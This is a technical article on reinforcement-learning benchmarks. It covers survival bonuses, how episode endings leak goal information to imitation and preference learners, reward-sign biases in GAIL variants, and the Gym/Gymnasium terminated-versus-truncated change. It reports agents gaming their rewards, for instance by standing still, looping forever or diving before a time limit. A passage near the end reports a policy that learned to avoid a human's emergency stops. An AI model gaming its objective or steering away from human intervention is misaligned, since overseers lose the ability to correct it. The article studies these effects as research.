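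The best bonus depends on the algorithm, so the experiment is consistent with the results of Mania and colleagues, who had to remove the bonus before their robots would walk. Their algorithm, ARS, compares total rewards over whole episodes, and in the Hopper example a bonus above 0.33 is enough for standing to score best on that measure. TD3 discounts future rewards and explores by adding random noise to its actions during training. A benchmark that fixes one bonus therefore favours the algorithms that value suits. Reda and colleagues tested only TD3 and caution that other algorithms may respond differently.

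Reda and colleagues also found that the effect of the survival bonus depends on how an agent controls its joints. In most of these benchmarks the agent chooses torques. In robotics and animation, it often chooses target angles, and a low-level controller works out the torques. An agent that chooses angles can stand still by sending the same targets at every step, and the bonus rewards it for doing so. They found that training with angle control was more likely to get stuck at standing still, especially with the two-legged walker. They avoided this by first training the walker from a wider range of starting poses and then returning to the default start. Someone who compared the two kinds of control only on the default task could have mistaken this effect of the bonus for a weakness of angle control.

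### Rewards without a survival bonus

The DeepMind Control Suite gives no survival bonus and does not end an episode when the robot falls. Tassa and colleagues built its rewards from a function that returns 1 when a quantity, such as torso height, is within a target range and decreases smoothly towards 0 outside it. Designers can average or multiply several such terms and still get a reward between 0 and 1. Multiplication is useful for walking because the product of a height term and a speed term is high only if both are high, so a robot cannot earn a high reward by standing still.

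The suite also makes standing a separate task. Hopper has a "stand" task, which rewards torso height, and a "hop" task, which rewards height and forward speed. Walker and Humanoid each have tasks for standing, walking and running. Researchers can report how well a robot balances without adding it to the score for movement. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns at most one point, so the highest possible score is 1,000. In Gymnasium's Hopper, a robot earns that many points for standing still.

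Every episode in the suite lasts equally long, so adding a constant to the reward would not change how policies rank. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the suite, says users are not meant to modify these tasks, so that results remain comparable. Gymnasium instead lets users set the survival bonus and the other reward weights when they create an environment.

Continuing an episode after a fall also makes learning harder because, as Voelcker and colleagues note, it makes the reward effectively sparser. As of 2024, the best results they knew of on the hopping task were about 500 out of 1,000. To test how much of the difference between the two Hoppers came from ending episodes at a fall, they ran Gym's version without that rule. SAC and ALM earned about as much as before, while MBPO struggled, so the rule explains only part of the difference.

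Other researchers have rewritten the Gym reward so that falls need not end an episode. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) dropped Hopper's bonus and replaced the ending with a penalty that starts when the robot's height drops below 0.45. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) included a Hopper variant that never terminates and has the reward

$$r = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - 3\,(z-1.3)^2 + 1,$$

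where $z$ is the height. This variant keeps the constant of 1, but the constant no longer encourages survival, because the robot receives it whether or not it has fallen. The height term does that job instead. At a height of 0.7 metres, where the standard Hopper would count as fallen, it costs 1.08 points per step. The weight on effort is also a hundred times the standard one.

### The case for the bonus

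The experiment by Reda and colleagues is good evidence that a survival bonus can help an agent learn. An untrained robot moves forward very little, so it loses almost no forward reward when it falls. The bonus rewards it for staying upright before it can walk, which gives it more time to discover a step. Once it moves quickly, it needs the bonus much less. At a steady 3 metres per second and γ = 0.99, a robot that falls loses 300 points of future forward reward, compared with 100 points of future bonuses.

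The bonus also reflects something people want. A real robot that falls may break or hurt someone, and Gymnasium describes the goal of Humanoid as walking forward as fast as possible "without falling over". Someone with that goal may reasonably rank a robot that stands still above one that leaps and crashes, as the default score does. But that ranking does not determine how many metres of progress a second of balance should be worth. Hopper's stated goal mentions only hopping forward, and at the default weights a robot can earn a quarter of a 4,000-point score without doing so.

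A survival bonus can help during training without counting in the final score. Reda and colleagues trained with the bonus and scored without it, while Mania and colleagues did the reverse. Gymnasium returns the forward reward, the survival bonus and the penalties separately at each step, so researchers can train on the default sum and still report how much of a score came from moving forward.

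## How the end of an episode reveals the goal to imitation and preference learners

An agent that trains on Hopper in the usual way receives the benchmark's reward at every step. Imitation learning and preference learning have to work without that reward. In imitation learning, the agent infers how to behave from recordings of an expert performing the task. In preference learning, people compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the agent infers the goal from their choices. Both approaches are meant for tasks where a suitable reward function is hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

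To test such methods, researchers usually take an existing benchmark, hide its reward during training, and then use that reward to score the finished policy. A high score is supposed to show that the agent inferred the goal from the recordings or comparisons. But the agent is still exposed to the benchmark's rule for ending episodes. A Hopper episode still ends when the robot falls, because the designers knew that the robot was supposed to stay up. An agent that gets any positive reward at every step will therefore learn not to fall, even if it has learned nothing from the expert.

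An agent can solve CartPole or MountainCar by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward", according to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms. In CartPole, a toy problem, an episode ends when a pole falls over, so the agent keeps the pole up if every step is worth +1. In MountainCar, an episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so the agent drives there as fast as it can if every step is worth −1.

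### Turning a discriminator into a reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy. A second network, the discriminator, then learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. For each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$, it estimates the probability $D$ that the pair came from the expert. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then improves the policy using a reward based on $D$, and the cycle repeats.

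If $p_E$ is the share of the expert's steps that consist of a given pair, and $p_\pi$ is the agent's share, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs

$$D = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_\pi}.$$

An agent that matches the expert exactly would therefore get $D$ = 0.5 everywhere.

Researchers have used several formulas to turn $D$ into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares four, each derived from a different measure of the mismatch between agent and expert. The table shows the reward from each formula at three values of $D$, using natural logarithms.

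| Method | Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| GAIL, alternative form | log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| AIRL | log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| FAIRL | −x·eˣ, where x is the AIRL reward | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |

The discriminator's output $D$ lies between 0 and 1, so −log(1 − $D$) is never negative and log $D$ is never positive. These signs matter because the absorbing state after termination gives zero reward. With −log(1 − $D$), ending an episode means giving up further reward, so the agent is biased towards long episodes. With log $D$, every further step lowers the total reward, so the agent is biased towards short ones.

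Some changes to the formula, such as capping the reward, leave this bias in place because the reward is still positive at every step. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the cap as a remedy for unstable learning, which occurs because −log(1 − $D$) rises steeply as $D$ approaches 1.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) can give positive or negative rewards, but is not neutral in practice. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that a discriminator can easily recognise an untrained agent, so $D$ is low early in training and most rewards are negative. The agent then often learns to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

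### When a loop earns more than the demonstration

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the bias of −log(1 − $D$) with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. State 1 leads only to state 2. State 2 leads back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. The agent might instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

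Half of the expert's steps are moves from 1 to 2 and half are moves to the goal. Of the agent's four steps, two are moves from 1 to 2, one is the move back, and one is the move to the goal. The formula for a perfect discriminator gives $D$ = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, $D$ = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and $D$ = 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms, but its conclusion is the same.)

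For the expert's route to have the higher return, the rewards must satisfy

$$r(1\to2) + \gamma^2\, r(1\to2) + \gamma^3\, r(2\to\text{goal}) < r(1\to2) + \gamma\, r(2\to\text{goal}),$$

which simplifies to

$$r(1\to2) < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\; r(2\to\text{goal}).$$

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 0.02 × 1.10 = 0.022, far below 0.69. The agent's detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route. With these rewards, the inequality holds only if γ is below about 0.73, and researchers rarely use a discount factor that low.

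An agent can earn even more reward by never finishing. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and zero for any other. Just before the goal, the agent can either take the last expert action or alternate for ever between a wrong move and a right one. The endless loop is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ times as much as the final step, which makes it worth more for any γ above 0.618 and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

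### Hopper without an expert

In tasks that reward survival, the same bias helps the agent. To measure how much, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every state and action. The agent therefore received a constant reward of 0.69 per step and no information from any demonstration. It still scored about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score.

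A Hopper that stays upright for all 1,000 steps also gets this score from its survival bonus. The agent may therefore have learned little more than balance, which it would learn from a constant positive reward if each episode ended when it fell.

The agent also did better than behavioural cloning, a simpler method that trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. That comparison depended on another preset. Following Ho and Ermon, Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each recording, to make imitation harder. They note that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full recordings. Seven years later, Chirra and colleagues still kept every twentieth step and cited Ho and Ermon for the practice.

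The untrained discriminator serves the same purpose as a null agent. A score of 1,000 on Hopper is not evidence that a GAIL agent can imitate. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude more generally that a good policy is hard to attribute to GAIL's learned reward when an agent can often solve the task with any strictly positive reward.

### The opposite bias in tasks with a goal

Jena and colleagues ran similar tests on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square. In DoorKey, it must first find a key and unlock a door. Only success ends an episode early in these two tasks, but in the other three, failure can too. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is already open. In DistShift,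 the agent must reach the goal without touching lava, and the episode ends when it does either.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the trained agent succeeded, over three training runs with 20 recorded episodes each. The agents trained with constant rewards used no demonstrations.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
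| Constant, +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant, −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With a constant negative reward, the agent solved Empty every time without seeing an expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points. The perfect score of log $D$ on this task is therefore not evidence of imitation. In GoToDoor, the agent with the constant reward went to the nearest door, which was sometimes the red one. The trained discriminator raised the success rate from 38% to 93%, which is much better evidence that the agent learned from the demonstrations.

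The always-positive reward failed almost everywhere, even though the agent had 1,000 expert recordings, and its episodes ran to the time limit in every task. A researcher who compared the first and third rows without seeing the two constant ones could easily have concluded that log $D$ made better use of the expert's data.

Jena and colleagues recommend the last formula, AIRL's, as a neutral reward. It did best in their experiments, but all five of their tasks have a goal, so in some of them a tendency to end episodes early does little harm. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that the same formula caused problems in tasks with a survival bonus.

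### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

The fifth row of the table is a version of the repair that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed. Instead of fixing the value of an ending at zero, their method learns it from the expert's recordings. It adds one extra number to each observation, which is 0 in ordinary states and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. The discriminator then sees absorbing states from both the expert and the agent and assigns them a reward in the same way as any other state. If the last ordinary step gives a reward of $r_{\text{last}}$ and the absorbing state has a learned reward of $r_{\text{abs}}$, ending the episode is worth

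$$r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}.$$

If the expert never falls and the agent often does, the discriminator learns that absorbing states are typical of the agent and gives them little reward. If the expert reaches a goal and stops, absorbing states look like expert behaviour and earn a good reward.

The three-state task shows why this removes the incentive to loop. Suppose both routes continue in the absorbing state until they reach the same long length. The looping agent now moves from 1 to 2 twice as often as the expert, so $D$ = 1/3 and the reward for that move falls to 0.41. The move to the goal and the steps in the absorbing state are about equally common in both routes, so each gives 0.69. After an identical first step, the expert earns 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69 over the next three steps, while the looping agent earns 0, 0.41 and 0.69. They earn the same from then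 on, so the looping agent ends with a lower total reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset. The agent failed completely with −log(1 − $D$) and no special treatment of endings, even with 600 demonstrations, but it learned the tasks quickly once the repair was added.

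The method sends every ending to the same absorbing state, so when episodes can end in several ways, the discriminator cannot use that state to distinguish success from failure. Jena and colleagues blame this for the 26% success rate on GoToDoor, where the expert's episodes and the agent's both end at a door. But they used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so their implementation may account for part of the shortfall.

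The repair also does not stop the environment from leaking information about the goal. The imitation library's documentation says that it lets different algorithms "equally exploit the information leak". This makes a comparison between two imitation algorithms fairer. But an agent can still learn from the end of the episode that a human designer considered certain states failures or successes. A robot in a kitchen would not usually have that information.

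### Three versions of GAIL

A bias that depends on a formula can also vary between implementations of the same algorithm. *DERAIL* compared such implementations on its pair of three-state tasks, EarlyTerm+ (+1 reward per step) and EarlyTerm− (−1 per step).

The experiment trained three public implementations of GAIL to imitate an optimal expert, with mostly default settings, 500,000 training steps and 15 random seeds. The versions from the imitation library and from Stable Baselines, another collection of learning algorithms, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The version in code released by Justin Fu, the lead author of the AIRL paper, matched the expert on EarlyTerm− but did worse than random on EarlyTerm+.

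Two laboratories that each reported a result for "GAIL" could therefore have run algorithms with opposite biases. The first two versions would have an advantage on benchmarks of walking robots, and the third would have one on benchmarks where the agent must reach a goal. Neither advantage would come from better imitation.

The experiment also included a preference learner, whose results were less consistent. In both tasks, some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random. The implementation compared stretches of behaviour of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks. The comparisons therefore contained no information, and the learned reward kept the values given by its random starting weights. If these happened to have the right sign, the agent solved the task.

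### What comparisons leave undetermined

Preference learning usually works by fitting a reward function to people's choices. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward, the model assumes that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum \hat r_1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum \hat r_1\right) + \exp\left(\sum \hat r_2\right)},$$

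where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, while a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise $\hat r$.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If two 50-step clips have totals of 3 and 2, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the totals to 53 and 52, but the chance is still 73%. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine this constant, however many are made.

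*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proved that when episodes can differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which policy is best, as in the maze with two extra points per step. The comparisons fit both versions of the reward equally well, so which one training produces is arbitrary. In grid worlds whose episodes could end early, the paper found that the standard method performed catastrophically without a correction, with both human and simulated preferences.

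Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem comes partly from assuming that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. In a maze with −1 per step, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, but most people would prefer the first. They instead model preferences by regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Adding a constant to the rewards that changes the best policy also changes the regret, so the comparisons contain information about the constant.

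A simpler correction is to include steps in the absorbing state among the clips, with their reward fixed at zero. This gives the learned reward a reference point. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that this helped, but learned rewards still often had an arbitrary bias towards or against ending episodes. The bias depended on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If any loop had a positive total under the learned reward, the best policy was to repeat it forever.

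They compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward to accumulate with one that chose the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. All the runs used small grid worlds and simulated preferences.

### Removing the signal

Christiano and colleagues had already recognised in 2017 that rules for ending episodes carry information about a task even when the reward is hidden. They removed all variable-length episodes to avoid "this subtle source of supervision".

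For the simulated robots, the researchers replaced the rule that ended an episode when the robot left the permitted range of positions with a penalty in the hidden reward, so the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. They also removed the penalty for large torques, because a person watching a clip cannot see torques. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, although the game did restart.

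Even without early endings as a signal, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. This is stronger evidence for the method than the same scores with early endings would have been, because the agent had to learn from the comparisons that falling was bad.

Removing the endings also made new behaviour possible. With 900 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do repeated backflips. The standard environment ends the episode when the robot tilts by about 11 degrees, which helps an agent learn to hop forward but would have made a backflip impossible.

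A fixed episode length also prevents the undetermined constant in the learned reward from changing which behavior is best. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to average zero because the comparisons did not determine its level. If falls had still ended episodes, this shift would have given the agent a reason to fall whenever it expected below-average rewards, since those rewards were now negative. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may have adopted fixed lengths partly because the standard preference method performs so badly without them.

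Developers later built this precaution into the imitation library. The library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a preference learner in an environment whose episodes vary in length. Users can override the check with `allow_variable_horizon=True`, but the developers do not officially support this or tune their algorithms for it. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps and cannot exploit the end of an episode. A sister project, seals, which also hosts the *DERAIL* tasks, provides versions of common MuJoCo robot tasks with fixed-length episodes.

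The documentation allows exceptions, including for tasks where the ending reveals only something trivial and the goal is much harder. An example is solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand without the robot falling over. The developers ask researchers to disclose the leak prominently in such cases. They also acknowledge that early endings usually speed up reinforcement learning, since the agent spends less time in situations where its actions no longer matter.

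### The cost of fixed lengths, and recent exceptions

Converting a task to a fixed length requires new choices about rewards. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, did this for three Gymnasium environments. In Cliff Walking, the agent normally loses a point every step until it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. They let each episode run for 250 steps and gave the agent 5 points for every step it spent at the goal. They chose that figure based on what led to good learning with the true reward. In Lunar Lander, instead of ending the episode, they gave the agent −1 per step after a crash and +1 per step after a landing. For Ant, they only had to switch off the rule that ends the episode when the robot leaves its healthy range.

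These changes remove the leak, but scores can no longer be compared with those from the standard environments. The new settings are also defaults that later researchers may inherit.

Other recent work keeps variable episode lengths and adjusts the sign of the reward to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) deals with robot manipulation, where success ends the episode. It explains that positive learned rewards encourage an agent to "stay alive" and never finish, so its method subtracts the highest possible reward to make the reward at every step negative. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) has the opposite problem, because its episodes end when a simulated car crashes or leaves the road. An accurate discriminator makes most rewards negative, which weakens the incentive to avoid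 crashes. The method therefore adds an offset that moves the average reward to a chosen level, which encourages the cars to survive longer.

Both adjustments are sensible for someone who wants a working robot or a realistic traffic simulation and already knows whether an ending is good or bad. But the designer then supplies that one bit of information by hand, so a researcher who wants to find out how much the agent learned from the expert would still need to run the same set-up with a constant reward of the chosen sign.

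Chirra and colleagues fixed episodes at 1,000 steps for the MuJoCo robots, following earlier imitation research, but let the length vary in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, because fixing it "significantly degraded performance". Performance may have dropped because the agents had relied on the endings for information, or because fixed-length games are harder to learn.

The choice also affected how they developed their method. They used a language model to write and recombine reward formulas, starting from the four in the table above, and kept those whose trained agents behaved most like the expert. They ran this search on MinAtar's version of Space Invaders, with variable-length episodes. GAIL's −log(1 − $D$), the only starting formula that is positive at every step, did best of the four on this game. A search on such a game can favour a formula partly because it rewards survival.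 But the formula it found also outperformed the older ones on the fixed-length robot tasks, where a constant survival bonus gives no advantage, so this bias cannot account for all of its success.

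## Time limits and falls: when an episode ends

When every episode has the same length, each one ends because time runs out, even though the agent could have continued and earned more reward. A learning algorithm has to account for that missed reward, but for years much of the code that researchers used with Gym left it out.

### The wrong learning target

Many algorithms update their estimates after every step. The agent leaves a state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The algorithm then moves its estimate of the value of $s$ towards the target

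$$y = r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is its current estimate for the new state. This is bootstrapping, in which the algorithm uses its own estimate in place of rewards it has not yet observed. If the robot has just fallen, no reward can follow, and the correct target is $y = r$.

The error is to use $y = r$ at a time limit as well as at a fall. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could keep doing so forever. With γ = 0.99, every state it passes through is worth 100. If the timer stops it at step 1,000, the correct target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The faulty target is 1, the same as if the robot had fallen.

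The robot passes through much the same states at step 500, where the target is correct. Its observations don't include the time, so the algorithm averages the conflicting targets. If one visit in $T$ falls on the last step of an episode, the estimate settles at

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma\,(1-1/T)}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the estimated value is 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps, 75 for 300 steps and 34 for 50 steps, while the true value is 100.

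This error occurs only when an agent lasts until the time limit, so it affects good policies more than bad ones. Its effect also depends on the sign of the reward. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the faulty target at the time limit is −1, the same as the target for stepping through the exit, so running out of time appears as good as getting out.

The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real ending. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the most common one-line error in computing returns. The algorithm then learns "fake continuation values" for time after the episode ends. A Hopper agent trained this way would have less reason to avoid falling, because the target for a fall would include reward that the robot can never collect.

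### Two purposes of a time limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of task that need different corrections. In the first, the time limit is part of the problem, and the agent should do as well as it can before time runs out. In the second, the task has no natural end, and researchers cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience.

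If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In the simplest example that Pardo and colleagues give, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for jumping but loses 1 point on every later step in the trap. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, but an agent that can't see the time left cannot learn to do this. Adding the remaining time to the observation fixes the problem.

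If the task has no natural end, the fix is to bootstrap at the time limit, using the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ as at any other step. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

They compared both corrections with the usual method in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move costs 1 point, standing still costs nothing, and an episode lasts at most three steps. The three agents learned different policies:

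- The usual agent headed for the nearest goal even when it was too far away to reach in time, and so paid for moves that gained nothing.
- The agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stood still.
- The agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy if the agent has unlimited time.

Each correction gave the best policy for one version of the task, while the usual method was best for neither.

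### What the corrections changed

Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO on 19 of Gym's MuJoCo tasks, with and without the remaining time in the observation, using ten random seeds for each. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often learned equally fast at first, but the standard version, without the remaining time, levelled off sooner on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid. As its robots improved, they reached the time limit more often, which produced more conflicting targets. With γ = 1, where rewards after the limit would count in full, the standard version often failed drastically.

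On Hopper with 300-step episodes, an agent given the remaining time as input learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining a little extra distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". An agent without that input, trained with γ = 1, stood still and collected the survival bonus.

The dive is a good policy for travelling as far as possible in 300 steps but a poor one for hopping. Gymnasium's description of Hopper includes no time limit, but the usual score counts only the reward from the first 1,000 steps. Adding the remaining time to the observation may therefore raise the score partly because the agent learns to dive at the end.

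Bootstrapping at the limit has the opposite effect, since the agent learns as if the episode will continue. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or more than two simulated hours. They also built a task in which a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. They trained agents for 50 steps at a time, usually enough to reach one target, and tested them for 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit reached far more targets than the standard agent.

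The error had also influenced a published conclusion. Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. In 2017, Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton reported that a large buffer can seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result on one of the same tasks, a maze with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, averaging over 30 seeds. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference, so most of the apparent harm from large buffers on this task came from the handling of the time limit. They argue that faulty targets make stored experience go out of date, because how often an agent runs out of time changes as it learns. They did not repeat the test on the earlier paper's other tasks.

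Reda and colleagues tested the same correction with a different algorithm and physics engine. They trained TD3 on walking robots in Bullet, ten times per setting, with and without bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit. Bootstrapping improved results significantly, most clearly for Ant and HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's episodes never end in a fall, so they all reach the limit, and Ant reaches it more readily than less stable robots do. These robots should benefit most from the correction if the faulty target causes the harm. Reda and colleagues add that papers often overlook the choice of whether to bootstrap at the limit, or leave it undocumented. Two published HalfCheetah results could therefore differ because of one line of code that neither paper mentions.

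Another remedy is to let the simulation run past the limit until the missing reward is too small to matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the missing part of the return. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ and the simulation continues for $n$ extra steps, the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{n}\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, bringing the error below 1 point takes 459 extra steps, which would lengthen a 1,000-step episode by almost half. Unlike bootstrapping, this method doesn't depend on the accuracy of the learner's own estimates, but it takes more computation.

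Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents that don't receive the time as an input often do fairly well. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, as with the five-minute cap in Atari games. The observation may contain clues to the time, such as distance travelled, or a low discount factor may make later rewards unimportant. These exceptions help explain how the error persisted in working code.

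### One signal for two kinds of ending

Gym made the error easy to make. By default, it wrapped its environments so that each episode ended after a set number of steps. After every action, the environment returned an observation, a reward, a true-or-false value called `done`, and a dictionary of extra information. The `done` value was true both when a robot fell and when time ran out. A separate entry in the dictionary, `TimeLimit.truncated`, showed whether the time limit had ended the episode.

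Many programmers didn't know about that entry. The obvious way to write the learning target was

`reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value`

which removes the future reward at every ending, including a time limit. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, users made this mistake because the documentation did not cover the issue. In July 2022, its developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one, for the library TensorFlow Agents, handled time limits correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, in which the environment returns a discount factor instead of `done`.

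The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* went further, stating that "a majority of deep reinforcement learning algorithm implementations are incorrect" for this reason. The notes don't give a count to support this, but someone who learned DQN from one of the other three tutorials would have copied the error.

Gym 0.26 replaced `done` with two values, `terminated` and `truncated`, and Gymnasium kept them. As the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* shows, the corrected target differs from the old one by a single word:

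`reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * next_value`

The developers had considered less disruptive designs, such as a special version of `done` that also recorded why the episode ended. They rejected this because old programs would have kept running and ignored the new information. Returning five items instead of four forced people to look at their code again, though not necessarily to correct it, since they could restore the old behaviour by combining the two values into one.

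A related problem arose when researchers ran many copies of an environment at once. To bootstrap at a time limit, the algorithm needs the last observation of the episode. These environments used to reset immediately and return the first observation of the next episode, putting the last observation of the old one in the dictionary of extra information. Code that didn't read it from there could use the value of the next episode's first state instead of the value of the state where time ran out. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* describes the change that made environments return the final observation directly.

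It is not always clear which endings should count as terminations. In Gym's car-racing task, version 2 treated finishing the final lap as truncation. Version 3 changed it back to termination, according to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, whose version history doesn't mention the earlier change to truncation. Towers and colleagues explain that if the finish is a termination, an agent loses no reward for driving in a way that would make it crash just after the line. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race will continue, which is safer but slower.

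Gymnasium's sources also differ on how to classify an episode that ends because a robot leaves the permitted area. Towers and colleagues define truncation as an ending based on time, but the documentation on time limits also counts going out of bounds as truncation. The choice matters because an agent that earns positive rewards has an incentive to stay inside the boundary only if crossing it counts as termination.

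*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that bootstrapping at time limits but not after true endings is now standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field. That ranking is doubtful, since the same survey cites a study of 250,000 trained agents in which three other choices accounted for most of the variation in performance. The experiments by Pardo, Reda and their colleagues suggest that how much the distinction matters depends on how often agents reach the limit.

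### The incentive in ending an episode on failure

A rule that ends an episode on failure changes what an agent learns even when the reward stays the same.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates this effect in a system where a human expert can trigger an emergency stop. The experiment adjusted an existing policy using an additional reward meant to teach it when the expert would intervene. Even with this reward fixed at zero, the policy learned to avoid interventions if each one counted as a termination, because a stop meant losing all the other reward it could still have earned. Avoidance took priority over everything else, and the policy's success rate at the task collapsed. The method therefore treats a stop as a truncation and continues to bootstrap.

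Ending an episode on failure also changes the data an agent learns from. If an untrained Hopper falls after 50 steps, Gym resets it, so nearly all its experience is of being upright or falling. Without the reset, the robot would spend the remaining 950 steps of a 1,000-step episode on the ground unless it managed to get up.

### Three Hoppers compared

Voelcker and colleagues compared three versions of Hopper: Gym's, the Control Suite's, and a variant of Gym's in which a fall does not end the episode. They trained three algorithms on each version, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

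SAC learns only from steps the agent has taken in the environment. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) extends SAC by training neural networks to predict the next state and reward, then using their predictions as extra training data. Aligned Latent Models (ALM) also learns to predict what comes next, but in a compressed representation of the observations. Voelcker and colleagues kept each algorithm's published settings.

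| Algorithm | Gym Hopper | Gym Hopper without termination | Control Suite Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | learned the task | about the same | struggled, but earned some reward |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | about the same | no reward |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggled | no reward |

A researcher would conclude from Gym's Hopper that a learned model helps, or at least does no harm, but from the Control Suite's Hopper that it prevents learning altogether. Voelcker and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, where the ranking of methods stayed largely the same on a new test set collected by other researchers.

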